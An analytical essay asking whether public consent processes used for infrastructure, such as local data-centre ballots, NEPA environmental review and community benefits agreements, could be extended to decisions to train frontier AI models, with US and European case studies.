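# Whether community consent processes for infrastructure could extend to decisions to train frontier AI models

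## What consent processes do and what a training decision is

A community consent process gives people who would live with a large project, such as a dam, a nuclear waste store or a data centre, some say before it goes ahead. That say can range from a chance to read the plans to the power to stop the project. In 2026, towns across the United States used one of the strongest forms, a local vote, on the data centres that house artificial intelligence (AI). By 13 November, voters had decided 47 such measures and favoured limits in 46 of them (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Companies train new AI models in some of these data centres, but no comparable public vote decided what they would train there.

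A data centre occupies a particular site, draws on the local grid and water supply, and needs permits from an elected council. Training a model is a computation that needs no planning permission of its own, and its effects reach people who live nowhere near the machines. Whether procedures designed for physical infrastructure could work for training decisions depends on what each procedure does, and everyday words like "engagement" and "consent" blur the differences between them.

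### Notice, consultation, consent and veto

Notice means telling the public about a decision before it is made, early enough for people to react. In Harwood, North Dakota, a charter amendment on the November 2026 ballot would have required developers to release more information to the public before the city could approve their large projects. Voters rejected it 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

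Consultation asks for the public's views but leaves the decision with the developer or the authority. US federal agencies consult when they prepare an environmental impact statement, the study of a project's effects that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires for major federal decisions. Anyone may comment on the draft, but the agency may decide against every comment it receives.

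Consent is agreement that a project needs before it may go ahead. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves the power to grant or refuse it in November 2026. Any development there now needs their approval if it covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or uses more than half a million gallons of water a day, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

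A veto is the power to cancel a decision that somebody else has already made, and it applies only to that decision. In July 2026, the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two bond ordinances for a data centre. Residents forced a referendum by submitting 425 signatures against each ordinance. Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* that voters upheld both ordinances on 1 December, which allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds. McCauley points out that the vote was on the financing and not directly on whether the data centre would be built.

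People can block a project under either a consent requirement or a veto, but only a veto lets the project go ahead if nobody responds. To use a veto, opponents have to find each other, collect signatures and meet a deadline. Residents of a small town can do this, but people scattered over many countries, most of whom have never heard of the decision, probably cannot. A veto over AI training would therefore be worth much less to them than a consent requirement.

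### Five powers

These procedures come in many mixtures, and a scale of five powers makes it possible to compare them.

| Power | What people can insist on | What the developer or authority keeps |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Information about the plan before the decision | Everything else, including whether to listen |
| To be heard | A channel for their views while the plan can still change | How much weight to give those views |
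| To get a reasoned answer | A written response to their objections, with grounds for the decision | The decision, provided it can give reasons |
| To bargain | Negotiation over terms, such as payments, jobs or limits on noise | Whether to accept the terms or walk away |
| To refuse | That the project does not go ahead | Whether to change the plan and ask again |

Harwood's amendment would have combined several of these powers in a single rule. It called for public information, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence. Residents would have gained the powers to be told, to be heard and to get a reasoned answer, but no right to bargain or refuse.

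A group with one of these powers may lack the others. People who can vote a project down may have no right to an explanation from anyone. But those who can refuse a project can usually bargain over it, because a developer that needs their consent has a reason to offer something for it. Groups without any right to refuse can sometimes bargain too, if they can delay a permit or make an approval politically difficult.

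Scales of this kind go back to Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and had come to think that much of what officials called participation was for show. Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are "nonparticipation", in which officials set out to educate or cure the people they have invited. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of "tokenism", in which people may hear, speak and even advise but cannot make anyone heed them. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of citizen power.

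One of her cases is a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six playgrounds for small children. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, and the plan put four of the playgrounds in the white district. When black representatives objected, a city official gave a long technical explanation about costs per square foot and available property. Most residents clearly did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers at the meeting could see that the budget allowed fairer options. The residents had formally been informed, heard and answered, but a reasoned answer is useful only if the people who receive it can understand and check it.

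The five powers differ from the ladder in two ways. First, they leave out Arnstein's top rung, where citizens run the programme themselves, because a dam's neighbours aren't expected to operate it. Second, Arnstein classes consultation as tokenism unless it is combined with other forms of participation, while the five powers leave open whether it is token, since one can investigate whether comments change decisions. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, and wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerless nor the powerful are a single bloc. The same caution applies to AI, where one member of the public may want a better medical model soon and another may fear losing a job.

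Researchers have since applied the ladder to AI. *Going public* (2023) used it to study public participation in commercial AI laboratories. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users of AI systems on the informing or consultation rungs at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about many initiatives described as participatory, in which developers and agencies run user surveys, hold one-off consultations or publish transparency reports without giving outsiders any enforceable right. These assessments concern the design and oversight of AI systems in general. The decision to begin training a particular model ranks lower still, because for most of the field's history the public learned of it only afterwards.

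### Influence, and the trouble with tracing it

Influence means a traceable change, caused by public input, in whether, where or on what conditions a project goes ahead. People can hold a power without having influence, even when an authority follows its procedures faithfully. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* analysed about 1,000 letter-writing campaigns aimed at 21 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed between 2012 and 2016. The agency responded to most of the comments, but the campaigns did not change the substance of the rules.

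The word "caused" makes the definition hard to apply. Researchers often compare what the public asked for with what the authority later did and count the overlap as success. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026), a dissertation on citizens' assemblies, cites a review in which 105 of 131 studies used this method. But the overlap doesn't show that the public's request caused the measure, because the authority may have already planned it or another group may have demanded it.

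A better test is whether the decision would have come about, in the same form and at the same time, without the public's input. Pfeffer breaks this into steps. The researcher first checks whether existing policy already contained the proposal. If it didn't, the researcher checks whether policy then moved in the proposed direction. The counterfactual, an estimate of what the authority would have done anyway, is worth building only if policy did move that way. The researcher bases it on earlier planning documents and interviews with officials who were present. The public's influence is the difference between that estimate and the actual decision.

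Evidence counts in this test according to how much likelier it is if the input mattered than if it did not:

P(evidence | influence) / P(evidence | no influence)

A minister's praise for a citizens' report has a ratio close to 1, because ministers also praise reports they ignore. A credible official's confirmation that a measure would have failed without the report has a much higher one. Fewer proposals count as influential under strict testing. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making*, an article from the same dissertation, applies the method to the 47 proposals of a Berlin citizens' assembly on climate policy and finds that only a small share influenced any decision.

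Studies that use looser tests find more influence. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 US environmental impact statements from 22 years and concluded that comments had altered the decision in 62% of them. The evidence is the agencies' own account of why they changed course. This is stronger than evidence of overlap between comments and changes, because the agencies state the cause. Still, agencies changed their plans for reducing environmental harm in 45 cases and credited the public in all 45. That consistency is suspicious, because an agency that may have to defend its decision in court has good reason to show that it listened. The 62% is probably best read as an upper estimate of comments' influence through this channel.

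A definition that requires a trace also misses some influence. A developer who expects opposition may move a route or shrink a reservoir before filing any papers, so no comment on record corresponds to the change. Input can also preserve a plan that would otherwise be dropped. One of the Berlin proposals did this by endorsing an existing plan to stop extending a motorway, and the documents showed no change. Other projects end for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of money or falling demand, and their opponents may wrongly claim credit.

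The problem is worse for AI training because the test needs a record of what the developer intended beforehand. If a company announces a model only once it exists, outsiders hear about it too late to influence the training. They also have no earlier plan to compare with the result, so they cannot tell whether anyone's reaction changed anything.

### What a company decides when it decides to train

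A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It consists of a very large set of numbers, which a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers. It begins with pre-training, in which the model acquires general ability by learning to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and particular skills, such as following instructions or writing software.

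The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a company has 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about three.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply; 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are common choices. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, describes such thresholds as an input-based proxy for deciding which models deserve extra scrutiny. Lawmakers would rather regulate by what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Computation is known in advance and predicts ability fairly well through scaling laws, which are statistical relationships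 between a model's performance and its size, data and training computation. The prediction can fail, and Belfield expects surprises during training. A community consulted before training could therefore see only a forecast of the model's abilities, whereas a dam's neighbours can learn the height of the wall before construction starts.

Even so, training a frontier model involves a decision that the company could announce in advance. A frontier run is long and expensive, and requires a great deal of planning beforehand. Belfield argues that before the run begins, the company already knows when it should start and finish, how much computation it will use, which machines it will occupy, what data will go in and roughly how capable the model should be. The company could tell the public at that point, while the plan could still change.

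A training decision is really several decisions, some better suited to public input than others. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that discusses community governance, distinguishes between decisions about how to train a model. In its account, the public has little to contribute on architecture, the model's internal layout, because it is a technical matter. Choosing data involves value judgements, but pre-training uses too much data for meaningful comment, so input is more practical at later stages. The values a model should follow are the best candidate for public input, because that question has no technical answer. Whether to train a model at all, how large to make it and when to begin are separate decisions, and these most resemble a town's decision on a data centre.

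At present the developer makes all of these decisions. Its executives approve a run, within limits set by investors, chip suppliers and data centre owners, and some laws now require developers to inform a public authority about their largest models. The public has had input on a model's values, at least experimentally. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model's behaviour, then trained a model on the result and compared it with one trained on the company's own principles. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) recounts the experiment and observes that Anthropic still makes the decisions about the document that now governs its models. The organisers did not ask participants whether to train a model.

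Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer's criteria for public participation, reproduced in slides by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), include involving the public as soon as value judgements become salient. For a dam, this happens when someone proposes to flood a valley. For a model, it could happen late in the process, when developers write its behavioural principles, or before any training, when they decide to build something more capable than anything before it.

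Frontier AI also "has no single centre of control", according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). There is more than one developer, and an agreement among the leading laboratories does not bind the rest. If a public managed to refuse one company's training run, another company might release a similar model a few months later. Unlike a community that keeps its valley by refusing a dam, the public would then have the disadvantages of refusing without the benefit.

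The first question is which infrastructure processes have given affected people influence, meaning that they changed whether, where or how a project went ahead. The second is which parts of those processes could apply to the training of a frontier model. The parts can be considered separately because some of them, such as a duty to publish plans before deciding, do not depend on where people live in the way a municipal ballot does.

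## Environmental impact assessment and the right to comment

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's effects that an authority must publish before it approves the project. The United States was the first country to require these assessments, through the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?* (Ulibarri, Scott and Pérez Figueroa, 2019) reports that by 2011, 191 countries had rules on impact assessment or had signed an international agreement about it.

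In an impact assessment, people comment on a project that does not exist yet, as they would in a consultation on AI training. The agency forecasts the project's effects, compares it with alternatives and lets the public dispute the forecast. NEPA traditionally gave people the first three of the five powers, but never a right to bargain or to refuse.

### The steps of a NEPA review

NEPA applies only to a "major federal action", which usually means that a federal agency is building, funding or permitting a project. Policies and programmes count too, and plaintiffs have used the law against government research. But NEPA does not cover a training run that a private company funds itself, however large the model's effects, because no federal agency has to approve it.

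When the law does apply, the agency decides how closely to study the action. *NEPATEC v2.0* (Munikoti, Nally and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of review. Actions that normally have no significant effect fall under a categorical exclusion and get no detailed study. If the agency is unsure about the effects, it writes a short environmental assessment. Only actions with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement (EIS). These statements make up about 1% of NEPA reviews, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025).

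An agency that must prepare a full statement first publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In the next stage, called scoping, anyone may suggest effects to study and alternatives to compare, usually within 30 days. The agency then drafts the statement, which describes the project, several alternatives (a different route, a smaller dam, no project at all) and the likely effects of each.

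For decades, government-wide rules required the agency to publish this draft and take comments on it for at least 45 days. The agency also had to answer every substantive comment. As *NEPA and Liberty, Now and Forever* sets out, it could change its analysis or explain why the comment did not warrant one. The answers appeared with the final statement. After a further wait, typically 30 days, the agency signed a record of decision, which named the chosen alternative, gave the reasons and listed any measures to reduce harm.

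People harmed by the decision could then sue, arguing that the agency had failed to take a "hard look" at the consequences. If the judge agreed, the ordinary remedy was to cancel the approval, as Hite (2025) explains in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. The agency then had to fix its review before it could approve the project again.

### Why courts cannot reject an unwise project

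A dispute over a ski resort in Washington State showed the limits of this protection. The US Forest Service had approved the resort on 3,900 acres of national forest and 1,165 acres of private land. The agency's impact statement contained only a conceptual plan for reducing the harm, partly because nobody knew how much development would follow outside the resort, and local opponents sued.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that NEPA does not require agencies to reduce environmental harm, or even to have a complete plan for doing so. The law exists to prevent "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Under NEPA, the Forest Service could have approved a proposed resort even if it expected the whole local herd of mule deer to be lost, provided that it had studied and disclosed the loss.

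The same case settled how agencies should treat uncertain disasters. Federal rules had required a "worst-case analysis" when important information was missing. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversaw NEPA, replaced this with a duty to consider reasonably foreseeable significant harm, and the Court accepted the change. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) describes it as a way to prevent unnecessary speculation. The 1986 rule still covered low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the possibility.

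A similar rule for AI training would be hard to apply. The gravest harms feared from advanced models have no precedent, so a developer could dismiss them as conjecture while its critics pointed to expert warnings. The rule's drafters would have to specify what evidence makes such a harm credible enough to study. Otherwise, an assessment might cover a training run's electricity use in detail but omit the effects that worry people most.

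### What comments change

Public comments evidently lead agencies to adjust their plans much more often than to replace them. Stava and colleagues studied 108 impact statements and found that agencies modified the alternatives under study in 78 cases, citing public comments as the reason in 69 of those. Agencies switched to a different preferred alternative in only 21 of 104 statements, or 20%, although the study also gives a figure of 11%.

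Ulibarri and colleagues looked for the influence of comments in another way and found none. They studied 27 federal water and energy projects in California whose final statements appeared between 2012 and 2017. They trained a neural network to sort the sentences of the drafts, comments and final statements into seven subjects, such as water, habitat and climate change. If the comments had influenced agencies, the final statements should have given more space to the subjects that commenters stressed. The comments often had a different emphasis from the drafts, but the balance of subjects barely changed between draft and final statement, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

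The two results are compatible, because an agency could move a pipeline away from a wetland and still write as many sentences about habitat as before. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect even a reversed conclusion, though they noticed no major reversals in the statements they read by hand. Stava and colleagues rely on what agencies say about their own motives. Most likely, comments often change details of a project without changing the agency's general view of it.

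The public probably has some influence before the draft, but neither study can measure it well. In the California cases, agencies often considered ten or more alternatives during scoping but carried only a few into the draft, and usually only one or two were serious options. Agencies publish little about scoping, so outsiders can't tell which options the public added or eliminated. A company planning a training run would narrow its options in much the same way. If it invited comments only after fixing the budget, data and machines, it would probably make small changes at most.

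Public comments led the Federal Highway Administration to reconsider alternatives for the Hoover Dam Bypass, a 3.5-mile road between Nevada and Arizona meant to relieve congestion at the dam. The project manager, Dave Zanetell, admitted that the agency had "grossly underestimated some of the alternatives and too quickly dismissed them". His team then took a closer look at an alternative from environmental groups and added features in response to public comments. This account comes from *Why Is the National Environmental Policy Act So Important?*, published by NRDC, an environmental group that defends the law. But Zanetell had little reason to invent a mistake by his own agency, so his admission is better evidence than a campaigner's claim of success.

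### Who comments, and who gets an answer

A right to comment helps only those who use it. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick coded thousands of comments about proposed housing from the minutes of local planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts, and matched the speakers to voter records (*Who Participates in Local Government?*, 2019). Speakers tended to be older than other voters, and were more likely to be male, homeowners, long-time residents and regular voters in local elections. They overwhelmingly opposed new housing, far more than the general public did.

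The people who would have moved into that housing mostly lived elsewhere and had little reason to hear about the meeting. AI training has a similar problem on a larger scale. A training plan is unlikely to draw comments from a future patient who might benefit from a better medical model, or from a clerk who doesn't yet know that the model could replace her.

Federal comment periods are biased towards business interests and organised groups. Earlier research reviewed by Ulibarri and colleagues found that business interests submit more comments than individual citizens do, and that agencies respond substantively to organised groups more often than to individual residents. In one of the studies, more than half of all comments received only minimal acknowledgement, and at some agencies the share reached 80%. The length of the impact statements also discourages ordinary readers. Munikoti and colleagues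 report that the final statements CEQ sampled between 2013 and 2018 averaged 661 pages. Congress has since limited most statements to 150 pages, excluding appendices.

The failure of the mass letter campaigns to the Environmental Protection Agency suggests that large numbers of comments do not make up for this. An agency has to answer arguments, and more copies of the same letter add no new ones.

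Comments from other public bodies may matter most in court. *Pluralism and the Environment Revisited* argues that the comments of federal and state agencies are a good predictor of how NEPA lawsuits end. A judge who cannot assess a fish survey can still see that the government's own wildlife experts rejected it. For AI training, this suggests that a public body with technical staff and a duty to publish its comments could have more influence than an open comment period alone.

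### What lawsuits change

Government agencies win most NEPA cases. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that agencies won 22 of that year's 31 appeals outright, lost three and had mixed results in six, a success rate of 71%. Agencies have also won all 18 NEPA cases the Supreme Court has heard. These rates are a poor measure of the law's effect, because an agency that expects to lose can improve its review or settle. A single defeat can also end a very large project, as happened to Westway in New York.

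Westway was a plan to replace the decayed highway on Manhattan's west side with one that would run partly through about 200 acres of landfill in the Hudson River. The 1977 impact statement called the water between the old piers "biologically impoverished". Later sampling found many young striped bass there in winter, and federal environmental and wildlife agencies objected to the landfill. The Army Corps of Engineers still granted a permit in 1981.

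Opponents sued under NEPA and the Clean Water Act. In 1982 a federal judge, Thomas Griesa, blocked the project because the agencies had not properly disclosed the effect on the fish. The Corps studied the river again and predicted significant harm to the striped bass in its new draft, but it called the harm minor in its final statement and granted a second permit. Griesa found no adequate explanation for the change and blocked the project again in August 1985. An appeals court upheld his decision on the permit in September, less than three weeks before the deadline to exchange the highway's federal money for other transport funds. New York abandoned Westway and used the money for public transport and a more modest road.

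The evidence that the lawsuit caused this is strong. The governor, the mayor and the president had all supported the project, and the government had twice issued the permit. The courts required an honest account of how the project would affect the fish, but they never ruled that Westway was a bad idea or that New York could not build it. The deadline arrived before the Corps had produced an account that could survive in court. The plaintiffs had no power to refuse the project, but NEPA and the Clean Water Act let them delay it long enough to stop it.

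### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The federal government has since removed much of this power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*, CEQ rescinded the government-wide rules that agencies had followed for nearly five decades on 11 April 2025. This followed court decisions and an executive order from President Trump. Munikoti and colleagues note that, as a result, agencies no longer face a general requirement to release a draft statement for comment.

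Agencies now set their own procedures. In 2025, 16 of them announced new ones at about the same time and gave the public 30 days to comment on several hundred pages of changes, according to a joint letter published by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation. Some agencies still do more than they have to. In spring 2026, the U.S. Navy invited responses to a draft statement for 60 days, 15 more than usual, according to its *Public Comments* (2026). By contrast, a draft rule from the Bureau of Land Management, issued in November, would shorten comment periods and reduce the legal leverage of tribes and states, according to Planetizen's *New BLM proposal would slash public comment periods, environmental protections* (2026). Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Continues Systematic Dismantling of Public Lands* (2026) reports that the rule would affect decisions about some 250 million acres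 of public land.

The Supreme Court has also narrowed what agencies must study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a proposed railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. Opponents wanted the review to cover the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Court held that the agency needed to assess only the construction and operation of the railway because the drilling and refining were separate projects (Kranz and Perls, 2025). It also told judges to defer to agencies about where a review should stop. Agencies won 92% of the appeals that Danko and colleagues counted after this decision.

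The ruling limits what a NEPA review could reveal about AI, even when a data centre needs federal approval. An agency that approves a power line to the site could probably treat training models there as a separate activity. Its review would then cover the land, water and electricity, but not what the models might do.

The largest change came on 3 December 2026, when Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The table combines the earlier changes with BAAJA's main terms, as summarised in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

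| | Before 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft impact statement | Open to comment for at least 45 days | Each agency's procedures decide |
| Effects of connected private projects | Courts often required agencies to study them | Agencies may treat them as separate |
| Time limit for a lawsuit | Six years in most cases | 150 days |
| Who may sue | People the decision harms | Only those who also took part in the comment period |
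| If the court finds a flaw | The approval usually falls | The agency corrects the review and the approval stands |

The comment requirement for plaintiffs does not apply to projects whose comment periods took place before the law, according to the ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*. From now on, anyone who first hears of a project after the comment period closes loses the right to challenge its review. Early notice therefore matters more, but the rules that guaranteed it are no longer in place.

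The 150-day limit may matter less than it appears to. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo strongly critical of the bill, Bookbinder (2026) concedes that groups already involved in a review have enough time to sue. Bookbinder objects much more to the new remedy, which removes almost all risk to the project. Developers also gained a right to sue agencies that miss their deadlines. *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to Congress from legal scholars, contrasts this with communities, who can no longer get a court to pause a project on the grounds that its environmental review broke the law.

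### The European version

European law uses a project's type and size to determine whether it needs an environmental assessment. The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, adopted in 1985 and updated in 2011 and 2014, lists projects that always need one, including motorways, nuclear power stations and thermal power stations above 300 megawatts. National authorities decide which projects on a second list, of smaller or less harmful projects, also need one. The directive covers both private and public projects. This approach fits AI training better than NEPA's federal trigger, because a compute threshold could work like the 300-megawatt threshold.

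Under the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, the developer writes the environmental report, and the public has at least 30 days to comment on it. The authority must take the report and the comments "duly into account" and explain in its published decision how it did so. People can challenge the decision in court. Like the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), though, the directive lets an authority approve a harmful project once it has followed the procedure.

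Many of these rights also appear in the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information, participation and access to courts, to which the United States is not a party. The convention requires participation to begin early, "when all options are open". For a training run, this would mean asking the public while the company could still choose a smaller model or decide against training one. The convention also forbids discrimination by citizenship or place of residence, which matters when effects cross borders. Members of the public can complain to the treaty's compliance committee, but the committee cannot overturn a national decision.

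### Whether assessment improves projects or only delays them

Critics usually complain that impact assessment takes years and changes little. According to Saren, an American impact statement once took 4.5 years on average, and a quarter took more than six. In 1981, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had predicted that most would take no more than 12 months. Reviews have since become faster. CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements completed in 2024, 28% less than in 2020.

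Lawsuits can add to the delays. Opponents sued over 28% of the major energy and transport projects that needed a full environmental impact statement and finished federal review between 2010 and 2018. Solar projects had the highest rate, at nearly two-thirds, so the delays do not fall only on projects that harm the environment. In Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026), Jason Grumet, who leads a clean energy trade association, expects the new law to cut permitting for a major project from six to eight years down to two or three.

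Defenders of NEPA such as the Center for Progressive Reform blame much of the delay on small budgets and poor coordination between authorities. If that is right, agencies could speed up reviews by hiring more staff, without taking rights away from the public. But this reply addresses only the delay, and faster reviews would still be wasteful if they changed nothing.

The better defence is that assessment improves projects before the public sees them. An agency that knows it must disclose a project's effects, and may have to defend its account in court, has a reason to remove the worst problems beforehand. NEPA may also change who works at the agency. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) gives the example of a dam-building agency staffed by civil engineers. Once the law requires it to study fish, it has to hire fisheries scientists, who bring different priorities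 to its discussions. Agencies can also add protective measures that keep a project's effects below the level that requires a full impact statement.

Some evidence supports this early effect. Ulibarri and colleagues suggest that after almost 50 years of NEPA, officials and consultants know what people will object to and respond in advance. They also cite a study in which the impact statement had little effect on decisions, but the working group that prepared it did have an effect. We can't tell from either finding how many projects improved or by how much. Such early changes also rarely leave a public record, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

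The 2026 law may show whether the threat of lawsuits improved projects. Bookbinder expects agencies to put "absolutely minimal effort" into reviews now that a flawed review cannot stop a project. If the threat did improve projects, reviews should become thinner and avoidable damage more common in the next few years. If approvals speed up and nothing else gets worse, the critics will have been largely right.

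On present evidence, environmental impact assessment does more than delay projects. Comments regularly change project details, and a lawsuit stopped Westway. The threat of a challenge plausibly has benefits of its own, but nobody has measured them well.

Review time would be a serious obstacle for AI training. A run of 10^26 FLOP might take about a month, and a review of median length would last more than twenty times as long. A shorter study, closer to an environmental assessment, could fit into the planning period before a run. It might still influence the developer's decisions early, because a developer that had to publish its forecasts and reasons would want them to look defensible.

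The ability to delay projects gave NEPA plaintiffs bargaining power, which the statute does not mention. When a group could hold up a project for years, the developer could offer jobs, money or design changes in return for an end to the opposition. Under the 2026 law, opponents have much less bargaining power because construction can continue while the agency corrects its review.

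## Community benefits agreements

A community benefits agreement (CBA) is a contract in which a developer promises benefits to local groups, and the groups promise in return to support the project or at least not oppose it. A CBA puts in writing the kind of trade that the threat of a NEPA lawsuit used to encourage.

### How the bargain works

The developer of a large project usually needs something from a public authority, such as rezoning, a permit or a subsidy, and this gives local groups a chance to bargain. Unions, churches and residents' associations form a coalition, agree on their demands and choose a small team to negotiate. They can offer to speak in favor of the project at the council's hearing, or to give up a lawsuit that would delay construction. If the two sides agree, they sign a contract. Somebody then has to check, often for many years, that the developer keeps to it.

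The coalition's offer loses most of its value once the council has voted. *The L.A. Live Community Benefits Agreement* (Saito and Truong, 2014) cites practitioners who regard the approval process as the one time when community groups have significant leverage. It also describes a dispute over whether this bargaining is legitimate. Some critics call it extortion by interest groups, and others bribery by developers. Supporters reply that ordinary hearings often leave out low-income residents and immigrants, whom a broad coalition can represent better. Much depends on who signs the contract and whether anyone enforces it, and three well-known agreements differ on both points.

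### Staples Center, Los Angeles

Unions in Los Angeles learned the value of a written contract from their dealings with the developer of the Staples Center sports arena, Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG). They backed the arena in the 1990s after AEG verbally promised living-wage jobs. Once AEG had its subsidies, it argued that the living-wage rules did not apply to it.

In May 2000, the arena's owners announced a much larger entertainment district around it, later called L.A. Live. This time the unions joined more than 20 community organisations and about 300 residents. Marantz (2015), in *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?*, attributes the coalition's leverage to the unions' political weight and to a threatened lawsuit under California's environmental review law. The two sides signed an agreement in May 2001. Coalition members promised to testify for the project and waived certain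 legal claims. The city council approved the project three months after the signing.

The contract's list of benefits, the *Community Benefits Program* (2001), mixed firm duties with goals.

| Subject | What the contract set out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Parks | A duty to provide at least $1 million for parks and recreation, with the work finished within five years of a needs study | AEG paid. The park improvements were on time, but the recreation centre was almost six years late |
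| Housing | A duty to build or fund affordable homes equal to 20% of the homes in the project | Developers contributed to the required number, but 200 of the 377 homes were dormitory units |
| Wages | A goal of 70% living-wage jobs, and a duty to report every year | AEG reported meeting the goal by 2013, but filed no report before 2014 |
| Hiring | A goal of filling 50% of jobs with displaced or low-income applicants, and yearly reports from a non-profit organisation | The coalition placed hundreds of workers, but Marantz could not obtain the reports |

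Saito and Truong conclude that AEG met its goals, and their account of the hiring programme is encouraging. About 200 coalition members queued with some 3,000 other applicants at the first job fair, and AEG hired very few of the coalition members. AEG and the coalition then reserved hours for coalition applicants. By the end of 2007, the coalition had placed 338 workers at the arena and a new theatre. AEG benefited too, because only 3% of these applicants failed its background checks, compared with almost 40% of the general public.

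Marantz is less favourable, partly because he asks whether the benefits would have come without the agreement. The city's living-wage law and separate union contracts already covered many of the jobs. AEG could ask the city to deduct its parks contribution from fees it owed. One block away, a housing project with no CBA reserved more of its homes for very poor tenants than the agreement required, in order to meet the rules of a federal tax credit programme. That project had no three- or four-bedroom homes, but some of the projects AEG funded did.

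The agreement probably changed the size of some homes and where the parks money went, but it is much less clear that it increased total spending. The developers paid only about a tenth of the cost of the affordable housing, and public funds and banks covered most of the rest. The coalition also had little effect on the project itself. Some members wanted to rethink the whole design, but that did not happen, and most of the environmental measures the coalition proposed failed.

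Marantz's study is probably the closest thing to a systematic test of compliance, but it covers only one agreement, which had unusually good lawyers and organisers. By 2008, developers and local groups in the United States had negotiated between 17 and 50 contracts that they called CBAs, and one case is weak evidence of how often developers complied with the others.

### Atlantic Yards and Kingsbridge Armory

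In Brooklyn, the developer Forest City Ratner sought out a CBA for the 22-acre Atlantic Yards site, where it wanted to build an arena and 15 towers. Many residents objected to the project's size and to the government's use of its power to take private property. In 2005, the company signed the agreement with eight organisations, which mainly served low-income and working-class African Americans. Critics saw the contract as a way to divide these groups from the middle-class and affluent white residents who opposed the project.

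The developer also gave money to some of the signatories. Atlantic Yards Report (2006), a blog critical of the project, contrasted this with the Los Angeles model, in which groups agree not to take a developer's money. Only the signatories could enforce the contract, and a group that depends on a developer's money is less likely to sue that developer. But the payments do not prove that the eight organisations misrepresented their members, who had good reason to want jobs and housing.

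The contract relied on an independent compliance monitor, whom the signatories and the developer were to hire "as soon as reasonably practicable". They never hired one; the Brooklyn Daily Eagle's *Still No Compliance Monitor At Brooklyn's Atlantic Yards* (2012) reported that the post was still vacant six and a half years later.

A later agreement between the developers and New York State, signed in 2014, was much more precise. It set a $10 million penalty if the owners failed to build a public hall by a fixed date. They missed the date, and City Limits, a New York news site, reported that local politicians had to press the state to collect the money. The same dispute arose in 2025 after the state's development agency waived monthly fines for unfinished affordable housing, according to Gothamist's *Brooklyn leaders say NY can't suspend millions in affordable housing penalties*. A penalty is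 of little use if the only body that can collect it prefers to avoid conflict with the developer.

The coalition at the Kingsbridge Armory, a huge vacant building in the Bronx, was stronger. In December 2009, the city council rejected a plan for a shopping mall there after a campaign over living wages, so the next developer, which wanted to build nine ice rinks, knew that local opposition could stop a project. Norwood News' *Armory Benefits Agreement Results From Marathon Negotiation Dance* describes how volunteers from the Northwest Bronx Community and Clergy Coalition negotiated with that developer for four months. In April 2013, the coalition and nearly 30 other groups signed a CBA that the community itself could enforce.

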